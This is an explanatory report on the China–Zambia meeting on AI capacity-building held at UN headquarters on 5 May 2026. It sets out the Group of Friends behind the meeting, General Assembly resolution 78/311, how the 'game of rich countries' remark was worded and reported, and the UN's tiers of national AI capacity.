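# The China–Zambia meeting on AI capacity-building at the United Nations, 5 May 2026

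## What happened at UN headquarters on 5 May 2026?

On 5 May 2026, China, Zambia and the China Association for Science and Technology held a meeting at United Nations headquarters in New York on helping developing countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions needed for artificial intelligence (AI). The two countries' ambassadors to the UN, Fu Cong and Chola Milambo, chaired it for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a diplomatic grouping. Fu warned that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (*Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, 2026). His deputy, Sun Lei, said much the same that afternoon at a separate event in another building.

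The meeting lasted one morning and adopted nothing. It is notable mainly because China, which builds some of the strongest AI models in the world, proposed with Zambia as co-host to share the means of using and building them with countries that have few.

### The terms

AI capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data, models and institutions it needs to use, adapt, build and govern AI. The term covers both a one-week seminar for officials and a national data centre, which can cost thousands of times as much, so it is useful to check which kind a speaker means.

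In the AI industry, "compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Training is the calculation that produces a model, and for the largest models it uses a great deal of hardware for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less compute for each question, but the need for compute continues for as long as people use the model.

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with suitable machines can download, run and adapt the model. Chinese officials generally call this "open source", an older term from software. Strictly, that term also covers the training code and information about the data, which AI developers publish much less often. A poor country that uses an open-weight model avoids the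 cost of training one, but it still needs the compute to run it and people who know how.

The AI divide is the gap, between countries and within them, in the ability to use, build and govern AI. At a workshop in Shanghai in September 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI capacities were held by "a handful of powerful companies – and even fewer countries", according to UN Geneva's *Make AI work for everyone, UN chief says* (2024). The people and countries with the least AI capacity are largely in the Global South, the usual UN shorthand for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. China counts itself among these countries, so it can speak for the Global South as a member while also offering help as a supplier.

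The occasion for the meeting was the STI Forum, the UN's yearly forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims UN members have set for 2030. Zambia and Austria co-chaired the eleventh forum on 6 and 7 May 2026, according to *Zambia Urges Inclusive Innovation and Global Partnerships at UN STI Forum* (Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN, 2026). Governments, UN agencies and private bodies hold side events around the forum and choose the subjects and speakers themselves.

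The third organiser, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), is the national body of Chinese scientific societies, and the Communist Party leads it. CAST runs consultative committees for its dealings with the UN. Two of them, one on disaster risk and one on spatial planning, helped organise a session for small island states the same day, according to the UN's *Side Events Programme* (2026) for off-site events.

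A Group of Friends is an informal group of UN member states that promotes one subject and cannot make binding decisions. China and Zambia launched theirs on 3 December 2024, according to Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*. Five months earlier, the General Assembly had adopted resolution 78/311, China's text on AI capacity-building.

### The meeting in Conference Room 11

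The United Nations' *Side Events Programme* (2026) for headquarters lists the meeting as event HQ-1, "AI Empowering Engineering Capacity Building", from 10:00 to 11:15 in Conference Room 11. It was one of sixteen side events on that list. At the same hour, Belgium, India and South Africa held a panel on science and multilateral cooperation, and the UN's food agency held one on farm technology. In their own description of the meeting, the organisers advertised "practical experiences and projects" in applying AI to engineering capacity. The UN Secretariat included a notice in the programme that it was not responsible for anything the organisers supplied.

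UN Web TV's recording, *AI Empowering Engineering Capacity-Building*, lasts two hours and 28 minutes, about twice the length of the slot. Its full title also includes the name of the Group of Friends, which fits a morning that was both a technical session with scientists and a diplomatic meeting of the group. UN Web TV lists case studies, keynote remarks by scientists and interactive discussion, and gives the purpose as supporting resolution 78/311 and the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that UN members reached in September 2024.

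More than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations attended, according to both the China Association for Science and Technology's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI* (2026) and Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026). The same three organisers held a side event at the STI Forum in May 2025, which drew over 100 people from more than 70 countries and organisations, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation* (2025). Attendance was therefore somewhat higher in 2026, but fewer countries and organisations were represented. Both counts combine countries with organisations, so "over 50" does not necessarily mean 50 governments.

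Fu made three points in a speech of roughly five hundred words. First, he called for a "people-centered and innovation-driven approach" and for what Chinese policy calls "AI+", the addition of AI to existing fields. He listed public well-being, industry, culture and the training of talent among these fields. Second, he said the Group of Friends should produce practical results by promoting open-source AI and closer cooperation in "computing power, data, and talent". His third point was multilateralism. He said China backs a central role for the UN and that the group should support two new UN bodies, the Scientific Panel on AI (40 experts who assess the evidence) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (a forum for governments, due to hold its first session that July).

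Fu's warning about a game comes at the end of the third point, in the same sentence as his request that all countries, especially those of the Global South, be able to take an effective part in global governance. As worded, his complaint is about which countries get to help make the rules. A reader who sees the phrase alone will probably take it as a remark about who can afford chips.

Milambo said that gaps in computing power, data and financing could widen the distance between developed and developing economies, according to the *China Daily* report *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026). Fu's list of things to cooperate on also included computing power and data, with "talent" in place of financing. Fu did promise that China and Zambia would "mobilize more resources", but he didn't give an amount or say who would pay.

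Milambo said the question for Zambia and its partners was now how to engage with AI on terms that are inclusive, fair and guided by their own development priorities, rather than whether to engage at all. "Capacity building is not a transfer, it is a partnership," he said. He also asked for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions, according to *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN, 2026). This request was closer to the meeting's official title than anything in his co-chair's published remarks, which did not include the word "engineering".

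Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, argued for China as a supplier. He described a Chinese path of open-source AI and open innovation, cited figures on patents and the size of China's open-source communities, and pointed to the General Assembly resolution as evidence of what China had already done through the UN. The Permanent Mission of Zambia to the UN highlighted his more everyday examples, AI tutoring in secondary schools and AI tools for medical diagnosis, and noted that he wanted to move from consensus to practical cooperation.

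Luo Hui, who spoke for CAST and holds a post in its Communist Party leadership group, made nearly the same point, saying that work should move from "framework consensus" to "sector-specific deep dives". This seems to explain the 2026 event's odd title. The organisers had called their 2025 event "From Divide to Synergy: Global Cooperation Frameworks for AI Capacity-Building" (Permanent Mission of China to the UN, *From Divide to Synergy*, 2025). If the 2026 event was meant to focus on one sector instead, engineering was a natural place for CAST, a federation of scientific and engineering societies, to start.

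Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, called for international cooperation based on policy, science and capacity-building. The Global Dialogue fits under policy and the Scientific Panel under science. Guterres had proposed a Global Fund for AI for capacity-building.

Scientists spoke next, and the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) names three of them: Guo Huadong and Wang Jian, both members of China's national academies, and Song Haitao, who directs the School of Artificial Intelligence at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They discussed AI in engineering, "deep space computing" and disaster prevention, though CAST does not specify who covered which subject. They also presented Chinese projects that use AI to benefit the Global South. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, and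 directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. He also sits on the UN's Scientific Panel, according to the speaker list in eTrade for all's *AI for Good Global Summit*. CAST presented him as one of its "consultants to the UN".

People from the World Federation of Engineering Organizations also took part, and national delegates spoke. CAST reports that they praised the Group of Friends and China's scientists and hoped to set up further frameworks for cooperation. It does not name any of them.

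### What came out of it

The meeting produced no decision, negotiated text or pledge of money. Side events cannot adopt anything, so this is not a sign of failure, but it limits what anyone can later say was agreed there.

Fu made one concrete announcement: at the end of May, the group and the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) would hold a workshop in Zhejiang, a province of eastern China, on AI skills and governance for Africa and the Asia-Pacific. The workshop was less than four weeks away, so the organisers must have settled on the date well before the meeting. Zhang reported the plan as "regional workshops in Africa and the Asia-Pacific", but in Fu's text there is only one workshop, and the participants travel to China for it.

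Such events tend to produce modest documents. The summary that the organisers filed with the UN after their 2025 meeting is a filled-in form, with the instruction "one to two paragraphs" still in a heading. It opens by describing AI as a possible "global public good" and urging help for the Global South, in general terms that Fu used again a year later. Such a summary records what the hosts want readers to know about their event and does not commit any government, including their own, to anything.

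### Sun Lei's speech at the AI for Good Lab

Sun Lei's version of the warning comes from the 2026 AI for Good Lab, which ran from 13:15 to 15:00 in Labouisse Hall, on the basement level of 3 UN Plaza. If the meeting in Conference Room 11 started on time, it would have finished before the Lab began, even with its overrun. The United Nations' off-site programme lists the Lab's organisers as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's computing centre, the World Intellectual Property Organization, UNESCO, DESA, the UN Development Programme, the President of the Economic and Social Council, and China's mission. It doesn't name Zambia or CAST, although the list ends with "and more". The Lab was partly an exhibition, meant to show how UN bodies use AI to support capacity-building in member states.

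The two events are easy to confuse because China's mission helped to organise both on the same day, around the same forum and on nearly the same subject. The AI for Good Lab also has a headquarters number, HQ11, in the list of events away from headquarters. But the Lab belongs to separate work under AI for Good, an ITU platform with more than 40 partner agencies and Switzerland as co-convener. A special AI for Good Lab on health had already formed part of the 2025 STI Forum, with the World Health Organization among the hosts, according to a concept note by ITU (2025). ITU also uses the name for a standing programme that offers research projects, start-up support and policy toolkits to governments.

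Sun said more about risk than Fu did. In Xinhua's *Chinese envoy calls for promoting AI for greater good* (2026), he said that AI should "serve humanity and remain under human control" and that countries should balance development with security and strengthen technical standards. He also offered Chinese support for AI applications within the UN system, which suited an audience of UN agencies. He used the line about the game while discussing the widening AI divide and equitable access to the technology. A reader might expect that complaint about access from Fu, who had instead used the same words to complain about governance.

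Other governments also backed events on the subject that week. UNU-CRIS's *11th Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) describes a United Nations University session on building AI capacity in government, which Japan's mission supported and in which the university's institute in Bruges took part. South Korea's mission helped to organise a session on AI in public administration. On the evening of 6 May, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and Rwanda hosted "Africa's AI Opportunity" with Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. China and Zambia had the backing of a Group of Friends, which these other hosts did not advertise.

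### The wording of the warning

At least four English versions of the remark are in circulation. Fu's official text reads "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Sun said that AI must not become "a game only for the rich countries and the wealthy". In *China Daily*, Zhang quotes Fu as saying that AI must not become "the preserve of rich countries or wealthy elites". The full headline of Global Times' *China calls for preventing AI from becoming 'a game'* (2026) continues "for a few wealthy countries", omitting wealthy people.

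Zhang's quotation in *China Daily* matches the first 24 words of the sentence in the official text exactly and differs only in the last few. A fresh translation of Fu's words would be unlikely to match so closely. More likely, Zhang had an earlier draft of the English speech, or an editor smoothed the ending. The official text is safer to quote, though it too is a prepared script, and the UN recording has what Fu said aloud.

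"Preserve" is more idiomatic English, but it obscures the original Chinese phrase, 富国和富人的游戏 (*fùguó hé fùrén de yóuxì*), literally "a game of rich countries and rich people". Both halves begin with the character for "rich", which makes the phrase sound like a slogan. The stiff official translation loses this repetition by translating the second "rich" as "wealthy". Fu used these exact characters at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, where he called AI the common wealth of all humanity and said it should not be reduced to such a game, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

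President Xi Jinping had already used the phrase at the G20 summit of large economies in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024. The bilingual text of Xi's *Working Together for a Fair and Equitable Global Governance System* (2024) has the same Chinese characters and English words that Fu used eighteen months later. The Chinese text puts the phrase in quotation marks, as if Xi were citing something his listeners would recognise, but the official English omits them. BusinessWorld quickly put the remark in a headline, *China's Xi says AI should not be a 'game of rich countries'*.

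Xi's line took a while to become standard. Only a month after Rio, Fu told the Security Council instead that AI was "not a cake for a small group of people", as Zhang reported in *China's envoy* (2024). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned of an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025). Li kept Xi's image of a game but named companies where Xi had named rich people. Xi's wording was back by October 2025, when Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at China's foreign ministry, used it to open a workshop in Shanghai, according to the ministry's *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). So when two Chinese diplomats used it on the same day in May 2026, they were repeating their president, which is better evidence of message discipline than of a change in Chinese policy.

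Guterres has made a similar point several times. In New Delhi in February 2026, he told a summit on AI that its future could not be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In Shanghai that July, with Xi as his host, he said AI should be shaped by "all of humanity" rather than a handful of powers, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). His Shanghai remark about companies and countries in September 2024 came before Xi's speech in Rio, so the complaint was already familiar at the UN when China introduced its phrase.

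The two lines overlap, but the handful of countries that lead in AI includes China, while "rich countries" in Chinese diplomatic usage does not. A listener from a developing country could therefore agree with both speakers but come away from each blaming a different group of countries.

### Who reported it

Coverage came mostly from the people who held the meeting and from media close to them. The Chinese sources were the foreign ministry, CAST, Xinhua, *China Daily* and the *Global Times*, which took its quotations from Xinhua and the state broadcaster China Media Group. Fudan University's website later carried an English account, *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI* (2026), which comes from a post on the Chinese messaging platform WeChat. The Zambian mission issued a press statement. Two African outlets relayed it, iAfrica in an article that follows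 it closely and Efficacy News in *Zambia Calls for Fair and Inclusive Global AI Development at UN Forum*.

So a dozen reports may amount to three or four independent ones. CAST, Xinhua, the *Global Times* and Fudan, for example, all repeat the attendance figure in almost the same words, so it is only as reliable as the original count. The reports also repeat mistakes. CAST and Fudan both write that the group was more than two years old, and Fu himself spoke of "the past two years since its establishment", when it had existed for seventeen months. iAfrica dates Milambo's speech to 6 May, which is the date on the mission's press release, but the release places the event before the forum opened.

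The two co-hosts also reported different parts of the meeting. The Zambian mission quoted its own ambassador and summarised Chen, but left out Fu's speech. CAST gave Milambo one sentence. Xinhua covered Fu's speech nearly paragraph by paragraph but omitted the line about the game, which the *Global Times* put in its headline. CAST and Fudan omitted it too.

The record is good enough for the basic facts. The programme, the recording and statements from two governments agree on the place, the subject and the main speakers, and Fu's full prepared text is public. The record is much weaker on how the other delegations responded to the offer. Zhang mentions that participants from developing countries worried about unequal access to infrastructure and expertise, and CAST mentions their praise, but neither quotes a delegate from any country besides China and Zambia.

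## How did the Group of Friends come about, and what can it do?

The Group of Friends that Fu and Milambo chaired that morning was not set up by treaty and has no line in the UN budget and no vote. It cannot bind any government, including China's and Zambia's. It can help governments settle on a shared position and can draft or support resolutions, but in its first seventeen months it mostly held meetings.

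### Where the format comes from

UN diplomats first used Groups of Friends to help end wars. The International Peace Institute's *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking* (2025) counts the "friends" of a mediator or a peace process among the informal coalitions long used in peacemaking. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar set up the first such group to support UN mediation in El Salvador, which began in 1990 and led to a peace agreement in January 1992, according to the Universal Rights Group's *What are friends for*. Its four members, Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela, all had an interest in the conflict and none was a great power, which gave the Secretary-General more leverage over the warring parties. By contrast, a permanent member of the Security Council proposed the AI group and co-chairs it.

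Later groups mostly promote a particular subject. The Universal Rights Group counted at least ten that started in 2018 and 2019, and its partial list for New York includes groups on water, the safety of journalists and drowning prevention. These groups organise events around UN sessions, submit joint statements and lobby for particular resolutions. The United Nations' *Groups of Member States*, a guide to the blocs active in the General Assembly, covers the five regional groups and large coalitions such as the G77, in which about 130 developing countries coordinate on economic questions. It does not list Groups of Friends, but the list is incomplete.

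On 1 July 2024, two of these groups took opposite sides in a General Assembly debate on the responsibility to protect, the principle that states should prevent mass atrocities. Croatia spoke for a group that supports the principle, and Hungary, Switzerland and Costa Rica aligned themselves with it. Venezuela spoke for the Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter, which distrusts the principle, and Cuba, Nicaragua and North Korea aligned themselves with Venezuela, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide, Speakers in General Assembly Call for*. The co-chairs of Croatia's group also meet each incoming president of the Security Council to discuss the month's work, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Group of Friends of the Responsibility to Protect*. A Group of Friends probably has most influence when it has an agreed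 position that named governments will support in public.

The Universal Rights Group found that many groups of friends tend to dissolve or stagnate, and news of their meetings dries up. One remedy it suggests is a narrow goal with an end date, like that of a group on UN reform that worked from 2004 to 2005. The AI group's aims are much looser. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on* lists them as helping member states "make good use of this platform" and jointly carry out three existing documents: resolution 78/311, the Global Digital Compact and China's action plan on AI capacity-building. Governments negotiated the first two at the UN, while China launched the action plan itself.

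### What is in resolution 78/311

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on the day of that debate. The Assembly also proclaimed international days for fair play in sport, the Kiswahili language and conjoined twins.

UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has a preamble that gives the reasons for it and fifteen numbered paragraphs with the Assembly's decisions and requests. In eleven of these paragraphs, the Assembly "encourages" or "calls upon" others to act. Only the last sets a task with a deadline. It requires the Secretary-General to report on the challenges developing countries face in AI capacity-building at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, and to do so "within existing resources". Paragraph 2 encourages more financing for developing countries but gives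 no amount.

**Equal opportunities.** The sentence closest to Fu's later warning about rich countries is in the preamble. It says member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing, deploying and using AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights and promoting innovation". The call for equal opportunities suits China and most developing countries, and the qualification suits countries whose companies own the technology. By May 2025 the Permanent Mission of China to the UN and its partners had gone further. In the summary of their side event, they recommended protecting "the rights of developing countries to develop and utilize AI on an equal footing", although the Assembly had not declared any such right.

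**Technology transfer.** Paragraph 5 encourages training, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". That phrase is standard in UN texts and means the owner of a technology has to consent and can charge for it, so a developing country cannot use paragraph 5 to claim anyone's chips or models. Western governments usually want this wording, though it now protects Chinese companies as well. The paragraph particularly addresses developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so". China fits the second description, so it can act as a donor under the resolution and still count itself as a developing country.

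In paragraph 6 the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. This is the clearest Chinese concern in the text, because Fu explained it himself. On the day of adoption he criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The United States evidently did not accept that the paragraph applied to its rule, since it co-sponsored the resolution ten days after announcing it. The paragraph names no country, and an American diplomat could equally apply it to China's restrictions on foreign technology companies.

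A line in the preamble may have a similar purpose. The Assembly notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and cooperation. China often uses similar terms to describe sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised, but the connection to sanctions here is an inference.

**Human rights.** The resolution has more on human rights than China's critics might expect. The preamble recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and says AI systems should fully respect human rights. Paragraphs 2 and 3 also mention human rights, as did China's representative when introducing the text. These passages probably made it easier for Western governments to sign. Lingua Sinica reads the Chinese terms "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" as a way to promote state-centred regulation over norms that emphasise individual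 rights. The resolution only partly fits that reading, since it includes these references to human rights and recognises a role for companies, civil society and the media. But its protections are general, and it does not mention privacy or personal data, which would matter a good deal to someone living under AI surveillance.

**Open source.** The preamble notes both "positive benefits" and "potential risks" in open-source software, open models and open data. Paragraph 7 encourages governments to consider both when expanding the use of open-source AI. Both passages add "among other methods and business models", which leaves room for companies that keep their models closed. Carlos Correa, who directs the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, considers open models crucial for countries trying to build AI capacity. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for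 Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024) quotes both the benefits and the risks. In a May 2026 speech, Fu called for promoting open-source AI and did not mention the risks.

Correa also says the resolution contains things it does not, such as a call for common standards on ethical AI and safeguards against cyberattacks. Because so much of the text is general, readers can easily assume it includes whatever they think an AI resolution should.

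Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the text the Assembly adopted does not give the UN that role. Paragraph 12 supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in "international development cooperation", which covers aid and related work. On AI capacity-building, the preamble says only that the UN system has "an important role to play".

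The preamble says the resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. This suited both China and the United States, which could agree on development without discussing their armed forces. Fu said the military side was also very important, and that China broadly supported other countries' plans for a separate resolution on it.

### The American resolution of March 2024

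Before China wrote its resolution, the UN General Assembly had adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), on 21 March 2024. The United States introduced it, China co-sponsored it, and it too passed without a vote. The Assembly resolved to bridge "artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital divides between and within countries", as paraphrased in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Paragraph 1 of China's resolution opens with nearly the same words.

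Developing countries had also shaped the American text. At their suggestion, US diplomats, who took comments from 120 countries, added language on threats to jobs and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had worked since December to win China's support. China joined at the last minute, according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

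Beyond that shared aim, the main difference is that the American resolution deals more with rules, while China's deals more with what countries should supply to one another, including training, technology, infrastructure and money. In the American resolution, the Assembly encourages countries to develop "regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", according to IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. It also calls for protecting personal data and monitoring AI for risks, ABC News reported. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* stresses respect for human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. China's resolution does not ask any government to regulate AI. Fu called the two texts complementary and the American one "more general", which is fair but leaves out the American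 text's greater emphasis on regulation.

Neither resolution is legally binding, but the Chinese one did oblige the Secretary-General to write a report, and it gave China a UN text to cite for its later initiatives. Bloomberg undersold the resolution a little in calling it "largely symbolic" and judging that it mattered mainly for the contest between the two governments over who writes the rules for AI.

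### What the consensus shows

China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reports that 143 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored China's resolution. ABC News counted 123 co-sponsors for the American text, while Bloomberg reported more than 110. Correa reports only "over 27" for the Chinese text, probably because he was counting the countries that first put the draft forward. If so, more than a hundred governments added their names afterwards. Fu has credited a "core group" with helping China introduce the text, but did not name its members.

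Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) describes over 140 countries as "saying yes", which confuses co-sponsoring a resolution with voting for it. Those countries put their names on the draft. It was then adopted without a vote, meaning that none of the 193 members insisted on one, and the fifty countries that had not co-sponsored it also let it pass.

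Governments can accept a consensus and still put their reservations on record. The United Nations press summary of the session records no delegation doing this for the AI resolution, though it does report that Russia spoke before the fair play resolution to complain about the exclusion of its athletes. The summary is not an official record, but it suggests that the AI resolution was uncontroversial by the time it came up for adoption. Xinhua reports four rounds of consultations beforehand, where any objections could have been settled.

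The consensus is good evidence that in mid-2024 almost every government was willing to accept that the AI divide was widening and that countries able to help should do so. It is much weaker evidence that they were willing to pay, since the text commits nobody to paying. It also doesn't show that co-sponsors shared China's interpretation of the wording they signed, as the dispute over paragraph 6 shows.

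It also does not commit a government to the same position in later years. The preamble to 78/311 reaffirms the 2030 Agenda, the UN's plan for the Sustainable Development Goals. In 2025 the United States dissociated itself from an unrelated resolution partly because that resolution reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, according to a UN account of the meeting.

### From the resolution to the group

China and Zambia held a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building at UN headquarters on 25 September 2024, during the General Assembly's yearly gathering of leaders. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024) describes the meeting as a way to implement the July resolution. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, introduced the action plan there and proposed a Group of Friends, as China Daily reported. Paragraph 13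 of the resolution calls for "voluntary and transparent cooperation frameworks or initiatives", which is broad enough to cover such a group, though the resolution does not mention one.

The group first met on 3 December 2024, for about eighty minutes. Fu said then that good AI development required "robust security guardrails" and that AI must always stay under human control. His published remarks of May 2026 contain nothing comparable. Zambia sent an official from its finance ministry, whom *China Daily* identifies as Emmanuel Pamu and Lingua Sinica as Prudence Kaoma.

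In April 2025 the co-chairs sent questionnaires asking other UN members and international organisations what they wanted from the group. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025), Fu described the replies as plentiful and "very encouraging" and promised regular activities based on them. He did not say what the replies contained, so it is hard to tell whether the group's later work follows what other countries asked for or what China already had in mind.

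Fu was speaking at the group's side event on 6 May 2025. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain and the deputy head of the ITU also spoke, according to the China Association for Science and Technology. The first subject in the organisers' summary was AI for engineering capacity in Africa, so the engineering theme of the 2026 meeting goes back at least a year. The organisers also recommended using AI "to bridge ancient wisdom with modern innovation", which has no obvious connection to the resolution.

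Fu said in May 2026 that the group had held four open meetings over "the past two years". He did not list them, and only three can be identified with confidence: the launch in December 2024, a side event in May 2025 and the meeting where he was speaking. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also reported on a workshop hosted by East China Normal University in Shanghai in October 2025, but this is not the fourth meeting, because Fu counted three workshops in China separately.

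The fourth may be the high-level meeting of September 2024. It took place before the group existed, but Fu seems to have included events from before the launch. His three workshops apparently include one held in Shanghai that same month. "Two years" is also much closer to the 22 months since the resolution of July 2024 than to the group's actual age of 17 months. If Fu was counting from the resolution, he was crediting the group with China's whole effort since then. Alternatively, the group may have held another open meeting that drew little coverage.

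### Who attends, and who belongs

The reported turnout appears to fall from one year to the next, but the sources do not all count the same thing.

| Meeting | Reported turnout | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | More than 80 | Countries other than the two hosts, in China Daily |
| 6 May 2025 | More than 70 | Countries alone in CGTN; countries and international organisations together in the China Association for Science and Technology's account |
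| 5 May 2026 | More than 50 | Countries and international organisations together |

CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025) reports that people from more than 70 countries attended, along with international organisations. CAST includes the organisations in the 70, so its count implies fewer countries. The fall from the 80 countries at the launch therefore looks larger with CAST's count than with CGTN's.

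CAST counted the same way in 2025 and 2026, so the drop between its two figures probably reflects a real fall in participation, though not necessarily a loss of interest among governments. The 2026 meeting took place at the same time as other side events, and a small mission to the UN may have only one or two diplomats who cover technology. A launch also tends to attract governments that want to know what a new group is for.

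Attendance is weak evidence of membership, because the meetings were open and a diplomat could attend without committing a government to anything. *China Daily* names the United States, France and the United Kingdom among the countries at the launch, and CGTN names France again in 2025. Neither report calls them members, and the co-chairs do not appear to have published a membership list. The three countries may have joined quietly, but the available reports show only that they sent someone.

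Other Groups of Friends have been clearer about their membership. In the July 2024 debate on atrocities, Guatemala's representative said that her country had belonged to the relevant Group of Friends since 2006. China announced nearly 40 founding members when it launched a separate Group of Friends of Global Governance in December 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *The Group of Friends of Global Governance established at the UN*).

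Leaving membership vague lets governments that are wary of China attend the AI group's meetings without appearing to endorse China's policies, and it lets the organisers report a large turnout. But it also makes the group less useful for lobbying. When Croatia spoke on atrocities, other governments publicly put their names to its group's position. Fu's own summary of the AI group's work in May 2026 lists meetings, workshops and unspecified projects, but no joint statement or draft resolution.

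## What does a country need in order to use or build AI?

Fu wanted the Group of Friends to cooperate on "computing power, data, and talent". All three are on the list of what a country needs for AI in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report Guterres sent to the General Assembly in July 2025. The list also includes steady electricity, a stable internet connection and a plan that the government can carry out. Most of the report is about money, but it starts with what countries lack and sorts them into five tiers.

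### Foundations and enablers

Guterres divides AI capacity into "foundations" and "enablers". The foundations are compute, data, models and skills. The enablers are a national strategy and cooperation with other countries, which help a government organise the rest.

Guterres wants each country to have a minimum of compute and data storage that businesses and public bodies can use, with enough energy and a stable connection. A ministry that only customises an existing model can manage with a small installation.

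Data usually has to be local. A model trained on few photographs of Zambian maize will probably be poor at spotting disease in it, and an AI health adviser that works only in English can't help a patient who speaks only Bemba. The United Nations says many countries struggle to collect and maintain such data, especially in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or recorded speech. Around 1.2 billion people rely on these languages, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. Data that a government already owns can also be outdated or hard to access.

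A government can build its own AI model, pay for a company's or adapt an open one. Guterres considers building from scratch slow and costly, and warns that licences for companies' models can be expensive too. He favours open and shared models for places with few resources. He also suggests a global collection of working examples, so that an agriculture ministry, say, could copy something that had succeeded elsewhere.

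The United Nations report distinguishes three kinds of skill. Development means building new models, deployment means adapting existing ones to particular problems, and adoption means using AI tools at work. Almost every office needs some adoption skills, but very few need people who can build a model. Poor countries tend to lose the specialists they train, so Guterres suggests incentives for graduates to stay and ways for experts abroad to help their home countries.

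In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy. Among the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest, 84 per cent had none. A strategy is probably the cheapest item on the list, and it is easy to overrate. Guterres notes that many countries that have one lack a clear plan for carrying it out.

International cooperation can include sharing data sets, models and compute, so that a small country doesn't have to buy everything itself. But the country then depends on whoever shares them. Guterres wants governments to weigh both "technological autonomy" and cooperation, but doesn't say how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

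### From "AI nascent" to "AI developers"

| Tier | What a country typically has | What it needs to reach the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unstable power and connections, little compute, few usable data sets, minimal expertise, usually no strategy | A minimum of compute, data, skills and reusable models; a strategy with a phased plan; a national AI centre; broad digital training |
| 1: AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic compute in universities or government; early trials in health, education and farming; a small pool of specialists | More compute, priority sectors, a few uses that prove their value, stronger data governance |
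| 2: AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters, a strategy in operation, new start-ups, better university courses | Larger compute and data systems, AI in economic planning, money for start-ups, legal protection against misuse |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use in public and private sectors, stable power, advanced cloud services, a skilled workforce | The means to train large models, advanced hardware, frontier research |
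| 4: AI developers | Their own foundation models (large general-purpose models), major domestic compute, world-class institutions | No further tier |

The tiers have no numerical thresholds, such as a number of chips or internet users, so two careful people could place the same country in different tiers. A country can also have a tier 1 strategy and a tier 0 electricity supply. The tiers still help governments decide what to do next. For example, they show why a country with daily power cuts shouldn't start with a supercomputer. For tiers 0 and 1, Guterres suggests a small amount of local compute and rented capacity abroad, funded by aid or public money because private investors rarely see a return there.

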